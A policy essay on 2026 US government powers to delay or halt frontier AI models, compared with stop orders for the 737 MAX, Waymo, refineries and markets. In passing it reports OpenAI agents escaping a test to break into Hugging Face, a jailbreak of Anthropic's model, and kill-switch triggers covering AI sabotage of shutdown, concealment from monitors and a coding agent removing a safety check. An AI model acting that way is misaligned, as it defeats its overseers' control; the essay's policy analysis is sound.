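The United States does not require government approval before a frontier model is released, but it came close to adopting a version of this requirement. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*, a draft order proposed a mandatory 90-day review before release and would have given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. President Trump abandoned a planned signing on 21 May 2026 because he feared the order would weaken the country's lead in AI.

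Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June, made the review voluntary and cut it to 30 days. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, a developer can also ask whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model", and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that get it first. The 30 days end when those partners get access, so the public may wait longer.

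The order does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The legal news site Mondaq notes that this applies to the development, publication, release and distribution of new models. Perez adds that the order never identifies who may halt a deployment. On paper, then, a developer that hears nothing from the government is free to launch.

Testing agreements already gave the government another way to influence releases. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, in 2025. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials were not blocking releases at the time, but within two months their reviews affected how and when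 new models reached the public, as Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* had said they could.

### The GPT-5.6 delay

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it was postponing the full launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6* reported that the company described the limited release as temporary. Only around 20 organisations got access at first, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and the government had to approve each one. The request followed concerns from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reported that it was unclear what criteria customers had to meet.

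Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI said this was not how it preferred to release models, and that the standards the executive order called for were still unfinished. The White House then cleared the launch. The public had waited 13 days by the release date, which Holmberg (2026) gave as Thursday 9 July in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

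No law required OpenAI to wait. Perez finds that the delay rested on voluntary agreements. But a fortnight earlier the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic, which then withdrew two models from all its customers. OpenAI could therefore see what the government might do to a developer whose model worried it. A developer in this position will comply if

cost of waiting < probability of an order × cost of the order

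If a two-week delay costs a company $50 million and a forced withdrawal would cost it $1 billion, waiting is cheaper once the chance of a withdrawal order exceeds 5 percent. The company therefore has a reason to wait even if officials make no threats. According to Mondaq, participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that declines risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

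The public record doesn't show that officials threatened OpenAI, and the company had its own reasons to want a dangerous flaw found before launch. Still, it waited for clearance, so government inaction would have kept the model from the public, just as it would under a prior approval rule. The usual protections were missing. When the FDA puts a trial on hold, for example, it must give written reasons and answer the company's reply by a deadline. Because OpenAI had agreed to the delay, there was no order for a court to review.

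Secrecy makes the arrangement harder to challenge. The administration finished its review framework in August but had no plans to publish it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to release the framework. Until it is released, a small developer excluded from the meetings can't prepare for the test. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing" without explicit authority from Congress.

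### Proposals to slow development

All these controls apply to models that developers have already built. Several proposals in 2026 would act earlier, by controlling how fast companies make their models more capable. Companies also use some dangerous models internally before releasing them, as the escape of OpenAI's agents during a test showed. A rule about release would not prevent this internal use.

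In July, days after OpenAI disclosed that escape, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This means being able to slow development once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. According to Perez, the signatories included Amodei and senior figures at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

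*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that companies must slow capability improvements so that work on risk prevention can keep up. It proposed embedded evaluators and coordinated capability checkpoints, at which companies would assess what their models can do before going further. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day.

An older scheme, from Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, shows what such checkpoints would have to specify. Under this plan, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research, and other developers learn of the result and pause related work. The developers analyse the danger, put precautions in place and resume only after meeting a safety threshold. The plan could rest on public pressure, an agreement between companies, a shared auditor or a law.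 In any version without a law, competitors that agree to hold back their products may violate antitrust rules.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed that everyone slow down. Even if he was sincere, a slowdown could benefit Anthropic by preserving its lead.

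*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) discusses principles for legislation and describes steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles, including testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

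### The White House Accord

The industry's main joint commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it calls for four layers of control in each company:

- internal controls that monitor models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking;
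- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

None of the four layers requires a company to delay a release. An auditor could find that the controls had failed, and a board committee could insist on repairs, but the text quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) doesn't require the company to delay the model's release in the meantime. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only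 "a start".

In December the companies agreed that by the 31st each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held a board committee meeting by the same date. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work and that the pledges remain voluntary.

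| 2026 proposal | Would it bind anyone? |
|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | No |
| Amodei's checkpoints, September | No, unless companies sign a contract or Congress acts |
| White House Accord, September | No; Trump called it "morally binding" |
| Amodei's principles for legislation, November | Only if Congress enacts them |
| Senate draft on unsafe models, September | Yes, if enacted |

The accord could gain a little legal force indirectly. If a company falsely announced that it had met the commitments, customers or investors might be able to claim that it deceived them. Any liability would be for the false statement, so a company could avoid the risk by saying less.

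Only the Senate draft would have given the government an explicit power to refuse a release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models, imposed a duty of care on AI companies, and overridden state AI laws. Negotiations had lost momentum by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat.

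### When a delay is worth its cost

Delaying a release also harms people, though it is usually impossible to name them. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as Amodei expects, slowing it down will lead to more deaths. On a smaller scale, a model that finds software flaws can help people defend a hospital's network, but they can't use it while it is under review.

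Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how likely it is to find a problem and on whether the developer could withdraw the model after release. If, for example, using a new model brings 1 unit of benefit a week, a four-week delay means losing 4 units. If there is a 2 percent chance that the model has a dangerous flaw, and an even chance that the review would find it, the review prevents harm 1 percent of the time.

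| | Harm if the flaw goes unnoticed | Average harm the review prevents | Cost of the review | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the developer's own servers, withdrawn within days | 100 | 1 | 4 | Release now |
| Model that anyone can download | 1,000 | 10 | 4 | Wait |

The figures are invented, but the difference between the rows is real. Anthropic could withdraw its models in June because they ran on computers it controlled, but nobody can recall a model from every computer that has downloaded a copy. The gap between the rows may be narrower in practice, because even a hosted model can do permanent damage before its developer switches it off, for instance by helping someone steal data. If weaker tests meant the review caught only a tenth of dangerous flaws, it would prevent 2 units of harm in the second row and no longer justify four weeks' delay.

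Uncertainty about these numbers is a reason to have a way to delay releases, even if nobody uses it yet. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for "building the brakes" so that society can slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears. Building that capacity means giving up much less than an immediate slowdown would, but it also creates a power that somebody could abuse.

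The Center for American Progress fears that the administration could use its control over releases to punish critics, because it sets the standards, decides who gets early access and influences the release date, and because Trump has a history of retaliating against opponents. The government could delay a critic's model for a month while a friendlier company's went on sale. If the criteria are secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether a delay was meant to protect safety or to punish the company.

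A statute could limit that risk by borrowing the rules for drug trials. The developer would notify the government and wait 30 days, and officials who wanted longer would have to give reasons that a court could review, in private if necessary. According to Perez, Anthropic has accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The thalidomide case shows that, with a waiting period, an overworked agency may let a dangerous product through by default. But prior approval would let the same agency keep a safe model off the market for months without justifying the delay. The waiting period is the better choice for a model that its developer can switch off, but the case for requiring approval first is much stronger for a highly capable model that anyone could download and nobody could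 recall.

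## Stop orders in aviation, road transport and industry

Airliners, like the riskier medical devices, need a regulator's approval before they enter service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and two crashed over the next two years. To ground the aircraft, the FAA had to use a separate power, acting on incomplete evidence against a design it had approved.

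### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had pushed it down. Eight days later the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle such a failure. It also decided that Boeing must redesign MCAS, but let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

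The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, by its majority staff, describes a risk estimate that the FAA prepared that December. The FAA expected more than 15 fatal crashes over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if the design was not changed. The staff call the decision to keep the aircraft flying a gamble with public safety.

The decision looks less reckless on the FAA's own figures, because the agency expected a redesign by July 2019. As a rough guide:

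15 crashes ÷ (4,800 aircraft × 30 years) = 1 crash per 9,600 aircraft-years

About 350 aircraft flying for seven months is roughly 200 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash before July was about 2 percent. But the estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would react wrongly when MCAS misfired. If one in ten did, the chance would be about 20 percent. Boeing already had reason to doubt the assumption, because one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, said he did not know about that test.

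### Three days in March 2019

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the European regulator and several others followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". He added that no foreign authority had supplied data that would justify a grounding.

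Boeing called the FAA the following morning. Its staff showed Bahrami the two flights' paths overlaid, and they looked alike. They also reported that a part found in the wreckage showed the wing flaps were up, the only position in which MCAS activates. Bahrami went straight to Elwell's office to recommend a grounding, and the FAA announced it at 3 p.m. According to FreightWaves' *U.S. airlines, Boeing ground all 737 MAX aircraft after FAA reversal*, Boeing had also recommended a suspension. The FAA got decisive evidence from the company whose product it was judging, unlike a clinical-trial monitoring board.

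The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), relied on a statute that lets the head of the agency issue orders that take effect immediately in an air safety emergency. The FAA did not have to establish why either aircraft had crashed. It cited "some similarities" between the accidents and the possibility that they shared a cause.

The order let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. Operators could also get permits for flights without passengers, for example to reach a repair base or test a new design. An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court for review, but the order took effect before any such review.

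### Does approving a product make a regulator slow to stop it?

If the FAA grounded the MAX, it would be admitting that it might have certified a fatal flaw. In February 2019 its staff had drafted a review that found MCAS fully compliant with the agency's rules. That same month, according to the House Transportation Committee, FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to congressional leaders as a "one-off". Officials who have just reached those conclusions will probably want stronger evidence before grounding a plane than a foreign regulator that has not reached them.

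A 2023 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general gives this explanation some support. Engineers in the FAA's Seattle office wanted to ground the MAX while investigators studied the second crash. One made a preliminary estimate that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what the agency's guidelines allow. The Associated Press article *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023) describes the decision to keep the plane flying as senior officials overruling their staff.

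AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* instead concludes from the same report that the FAA was waiting for more detailed data. Wallace's *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation* mentions competing data suggesting that the two crashes involved different systems. The two accounts are compatible, because officials who decide to wait for better data are overruling anyone who thinks the existing data are good enough.

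The FAA can also act quickly against an aircraft it has certified. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737-9 over Portland, Oregon, and the FAA says it grounded that model within hours. The hole in the aircraft's side was obvious, so nobody needed to compare flight data to find it. Certification may slow a regulator most when the suspected fault is in something the regulator has already judged acceptable and is hard to see, as most AI faults are.

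Having several regulators helped, because China and Europe could ban the MAX from their own airspace without persuading the FAA. No MAX crashed during the three days in which the regulators disagreed, but 157 people died because none of them had grounded it in the five months after the first crash.

### Repair, validation and return

| Step | Date | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the second crash | 10–13 March 2019 | Crash investigators, Boeing and suppliers of satellite data |
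| Grounding | 11, 12 and 13 March 2019 | The Chinese, European and US regulators, in that order |
| Repair | 2019–2020 | Boeing |
| Validation | 2019–2020 | The FAA, working with foreign regulators and independent panels |
| Permission to return in the United States | 18 November 2020 | The FAA |
| Training and maintenance before each return | From November 2020 | Each airline, with FAA approval of its training |

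Boeing designed the 737 MAX repair but could not decide whether it was sufficient. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the agency worked with other regulators and review panels to identify seven safety issues behind the two accidents. Boeing submitted new software that used two flight control computers at once instead of one, and testers examined how it behaved when components failed. In January 2020, both computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly after a software update, a fault with no obvious connection to either crash.

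The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA had set no end date, and Perez points out that the return depended on removing the danger, not on completing the accident investigations. Under the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), every existing US MAX needed corrective work before it flew again, and airlines had to train their pilots and service the parked planes. The FAA also kept for itself the job of certifying each new MAX built during the grounding.

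### Cruise, Waymo and Tesla

In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. About three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to test and deploy cars without a driver. The department said the cars were unsafe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then paused its driverless cars nationwide, and General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024, although no regulator had ordered it to. The California Assembly Transportation Committee records that Cruise has lost both permits.

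California took a narrower approach to Waymo, Cruise's former rival. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said the Burlingame incident caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV acted on a pattern of near misses and did not wait for an injury.

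Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already voluntarily paused freeway rides in May that year and filed a recall report listing more than a dozen drives into closed work zones. It resumed the rides later in the year, and the problem came back. This time the DMV will decide when rides resume. It wants proof that the cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but has given no timetable.

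The DMV restricted only Waymo's freeway driving. The company's service on city streets kept running, and it can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. A human driver usually replaces a driverless car that is taken off the road. Waymo claims its cars have 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If that is true, a ban on all its cars could have caused more injuries than it prevented. But the overall figure does not establish how safe the cars are around freeway construction.

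The state's order also had effects outside California. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five areas where Waymo had allowed freeway driving, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo paused it in all five, although California has no authority in Arizona, Florida or Texas.

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) provides for targeted limits on location, speed, weather and fleet size. It also lets local emergency officials declare an area closed during a fire or similar incident, and companies must then direct their cars to leave within two minutes. Officials at the scene can therefore clear a street without first convincing the DMV that the cars are defective.

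A recall can leave cars on the road. In December 2023, after the federal road safety regulator had investigated for more than two years, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles because drivers could misuse Autosteer, which helps keep a car in its lane. Perez explains that the remedy was a software update that added alerts and restrictions, and that every car stayed on the road. In April 2024, after further crashes, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Drivers could keep using Autosteer during the inquiry.

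### Courts, direct orders and automatic halts

A US workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the site. The inspector tells the employer and the workers, and can recommend that the Secretary of Labor ask a federal court for an order. This protects employers from an inspector's mistake, but unless the employer stops work voluntarily, workers remain exposed until a judge acts.

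Workers also have a limited power to refuse dangerous work, but they cannot order a factory to close. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a rule protecting employees who refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. Two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory floor, less than two weeks after a colleague had fallen through it and died.

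Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can issue an order without first going to court if pollution poses an imminent and substantial danger and a lawsuit is impracticable. The order lasts up to 60 days, and the agency must bring its evidence to court if it wants a longer stop. The EPA used this power in May 2021 against the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands, after accidents there had showered nearby homes with oil. The EU's rules on major industrial hazards go further by requiring national authorities to prohibit a plant from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

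US stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading without anyone having to judge the situation. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The two shorter halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. The exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020.

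A circuit breaker halts trading automatically, so lobbying cannot prevent a halt. But because the threshold is known beforehand, traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it comes. China introduced thresholds of 5 and 7 percent in January 2016. They were so close together that, after the first halt, prices soon fell far enough to trigger the second. On 7 January trading ended for the day within half an hour of opening, and regulators dropped the scheme that evening.

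A share index also provides a single figure, updated every second, that is the same for everyone. A hospital could set a similar cut-off for its sepsis alerts, but it would first have to choose a definition of sepsis, and it would not learn which patients had the condition until hours or days later. That delay would remove much of the speed advantage of an automatic halt.

### Who can shut down a refinery

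A refinery can't stop as abruptly as a stock exchange. It holds hot material under pressure, and cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the explosion or leak that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Perez writes that federal rules therefore assign emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators", who follow written procedures. But the person who first notices a leak may not be a qualified operator.

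California changed its rules after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, which began when a leaking pipe ruptured while the unit was still running. Since October 2017, refineries have had to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one. This gives contractors and junior workers who see a leak a formal way to act on it, while leaving the decision to someone who knows how to stop the unit safely. Hospitals could divide authority over an AI sepsis tool similarly: any nurse could recommend a pause, and a trained person on every shift could order one.

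That arrangement still depends on someone recognising the danger. In 2014, high-pressure alarms went off at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, but the operators blamed a familiar problem with condensed liquid in the pipes. The cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

### A stop that was too broad

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. The Interior Department responded with a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. In June a federal judge blocked it as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed.

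The department withdrew the moratorium and issued a new one with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that finding in 2013, reasoning that the injunction covered only the original moratorium. A regulator that loses in court may therefore be able to reissue a stop with better reasons. This helps if the danger is real, but it means the affected companies gain little from winning.

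The department lifted the second moratorium in October 2010, but some of the harm lasted longer. Rigs had left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. One study that Perez cites estimates the losses at roughly 60,000 jobs along the Gulf Coast, while a federal estimate from September 2010 was 8,000 to 12,000, most of them temporary. The moratorium's effects are hard to separate from those of the spill.

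The FAA had a better reason to ground every 737 MAX than a regulator would have to stop every drilling rig, because the aircraft shared nearly identical designs and rigs can differ widely. Copies of an AI model can be even more alike than the aircraft, so a fault found in one is usually present in all. But the places where people use them can vary as much as rigs do. A sepsis model that fails at a Michigan hospital because of its mix of patients may work well in Oregon. Regulators would need to know whether the fault lies in the model or in its setting before deciding how widely to stop it.

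### A stop that left the system dangerous

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel, and someone switched off the electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions.

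Shutting down the burning locomotive was sensible, but its engine had been maintaining the air pressure that held the train in place. The pressure slowly leaked away, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll towards Lac-Mégantic, about 11 kilometres away, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people.

Canada's transport department then ordered railways to secure unattended locomotives against intruders and remove the handle that sets their direction. It also banned leaving trains unattended on main tracks if they included loaded tank cars of dangerous goods. The US railway regulator issued a similar emergency order. Software can also remain dangerous after it is stopped. Perez notes that an AI agent may already have scheduled tasks and sent instructions before it is halted, and someone has to find and cancel them.

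### How the designs compare

| Stop | Who holds it | Trigger | Speed | Review | Conditions for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX grounding | FAA | Air safety emergency | Three days after the second crash | Federal appeals court | Approved repair, training and maintenance |
| Waymo freeway ban | California DMV | Imminent hazard to the public | Six days after the Burlingame incident | Hearing on request | Proof that the cars detect hazards reliably |
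| Tesla recall | Tesla, after a federal investigation | Safety defect | More than two years | Regulator can reopen the matter | None, since no car stopped |
| Workplace closure | Federal court, at the Labor Secretary's request | Imminent danger | Depends on the court | Appeal | Set by the court |
| Clean Air Act order | EPA | Imminent danger, with a lawsuit impracticable | Immediate | Courts | Lapses within 60 days unless the EPA sues |
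| Circuit breaker | Nobody; it is automatic | Fixed fall in share prices | Immediate | None | 15 minutes, or the next trading day |
| Refinery shutdown | Qualified operator | Process safety hazard | As fast as the unit can stop safely | The employer's procedures | Written start-up procedures |
| Drilling moratorium | Interior Department | Disaster at one rig | About five weeks | Federal courts | New safety rules |

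Some of these features depend on the product being physical. Airlines register every aircraft, and airport staff can see whether a grounded one takes off. Nobody keeps a register of every downloaded copy of an AI model. Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent may also work through several companies' systems, so stopping one part can leave others running.

The legal features of these stop orders could apply to software as well as physical products. A statute could let a regulator suspend an AI system on preliminary evidence, allow testing during the suspension, make the order lapse after 60 days and require proof of a repair before the system returns to service. Such a law would work best for a tool with one main purpose. A health regulator could specify what a sepsis model must do before hospitals turn it back on, much as the DMV has told Waymo what its cars must detect.

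Perez argues that escalators, railways and process plants such as refineries could be regulated because each set of rules grew up around one technology in one field. General-purpose models fit this approach badly. The same language model may draft letters in one office and help calculate drug doses in another, and a repair that makes it safe for letters may not make it safe for doses. Several regulators could each restrict the uses they understand, but none of them could remove a danger common to every use. A single regulator with power over the whole model could do that, but it would also stop work in fields where it could not judge the resulting harm.

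## Government orders against AI models in the United States and Asia

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used powers meant for exports much as a regulator with power over a whole model would. Anthropic disabled two of its models for every customer the same day. Korea, Vietnam and China have enacted powers to stop AI systems, and members of Congress and California's governor have since proposed new ones.

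### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards against misuse for tasks such as hacking. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, had a more limited release, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Export controls can apply inside the country because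 US law treats giving a foreign national controlled technology as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* reports that Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no way to apply the nationality rule at the time. A billing address doesn't establish citizenship. Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software, so the developer may not know who is typing.

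Anthropic's other models stayed available. Access to the two suspended models returned in stages, with global redeployment on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. The order was a suspension, since access came back, although Anthropic described it as "recalling" a commercial model.

### The disputed bypass

The letter cited national security authorities without explaining the specific concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, but the company reviewed a demonstration and a report that it believed had led to the directive.

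Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software flaws that were already known, whereas a universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. If Anthropic is right, suspending Fable 5 prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used another model.

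The comparison is a good test, but Anthropic had a stake in the result and could test only the evidence it had seen. Officials may have known of a more serious use, or feared that someone would extend the technique to harder targets. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the suspension was a mistake.

Anthropic also argued that the same standard would halt almost every new frontier model, since no developer can yet make safeguards that resist every bypass. This objection holds even if the officials were right about Fable 5. If any bypass justifies a stop, every model qualifies, and officials can choose which company to act against. A better standard would require evidence that the bypass gives attackers substantial help they couldn't get elsewhere.

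### Authority, evidence, review and return

The Commerce Department had the practical power to stop the models, but its legal authority is less certain. Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Customers of a hosted model receive its answers, while the model stays on the developer's servers. In 2009 the department advised that supplying computing capacity over the internet was not in itself an export. Anthropic complied at once, without first asking a court whether the same reasoning applies to access to an AI model.

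Export law was also poorly suited to the alleged danger. Applied literally, the order would have left American users with access, even though they could use a jailbreak as easily as foreigners could. It would also have cut off foreign researchers who used the model to repair software. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, which solved the first problem but interrupted service to all its customers.

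The officials who issued the order found the evidence sufficient, but the company had no written account of it to respond to. Preliminary evidence can justify an emergency stop, as it did when the 737 MAX was grounded. But in that case the aviation regulator published its reasons, so airlines could compare them with what they knew about the two crashes.

Judicial review would have been difficult. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for Commerce Department controls, exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary statute for challenging federal agencies in court. A company can still bring constitutional claims, but a judge might never consider whether the evidence of a jailbreak was sound.

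Anthropic also had no published conditions to meet before its models could return, whereas California has told Waymo what its cars must detect before they can use freeways again. The June order was fast and effective, but it offered little protection against error.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress, H.R. 9917, would create a power designed for AI. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) notes that this was days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in by its agents.

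Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), large AI companies would have to maintain the technical means to stop their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use them after a "covered incident", which means any of these events outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
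- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The measures would have to be proportionate to the incident. The definition gives uneven results when applied to some real and imagined cases.

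| Event | Would it be a covered incident? |
|---|---|
| The reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | Probably not, since a person was misusing the model and no major harm had followed |
| The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | Arguable, since it began in a test but the agents left the test environment |
| A coding agent in ordinary use that removes a safety check to finish a task | Probably, even if nobody is harmed |
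| A test showing that a model could cause a disaster, before it has done so | No |

The loss-of-control trigger has no minimum level of harm, so a minor malfunction could qualify. But the secretary could not act on convincing evidence of an imminent disaster, because an incident must already have occurred. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which is closer to what an emergency power needs than the bill's definition. An amendment could exclude trivial malfunctions and allow a short suspension on credible evidence of imminent, severe harm.

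The bill may also have a gap in coverage. It applies to systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, a model launched this year would be exempt, no matter how large its developer is. Homeland Security could correct this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. Those updates would also let an administration change which companies it could reach.

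### Could an administration misuse it?

The president can dismiss a Homeland Security secretary at will, so a secretary might use a minor incident to punish a company that had criticised the president. The bill provides some protection by requiring the secretary to report to Congress on the incident and the measures ordered, and by letting the company ask for reconsideration within 48 hours. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from the order to seek review in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit.

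The order has no expiry date, and asking for reconsideration does not suspend it. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance to be heard. If a company earned $500 million a year from its AI systems, 25 days of disobedience could cost it a full year of that revenue. Most companies would therefore obey even an order they thought unlawful, and would need a quick decision from a court. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule or for the secretary to report to Congress.

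An automatic expiry, like the 60-day limit on emergency pollution orders, would help. The secretary would then have to justify a longer stop, instead of the company having to prove that the first order was wrong. The courts' treatment of the drilling moratorium showed that officials can reissue a blocked order with better reasons, so the limit would have to cover renewed orders too.

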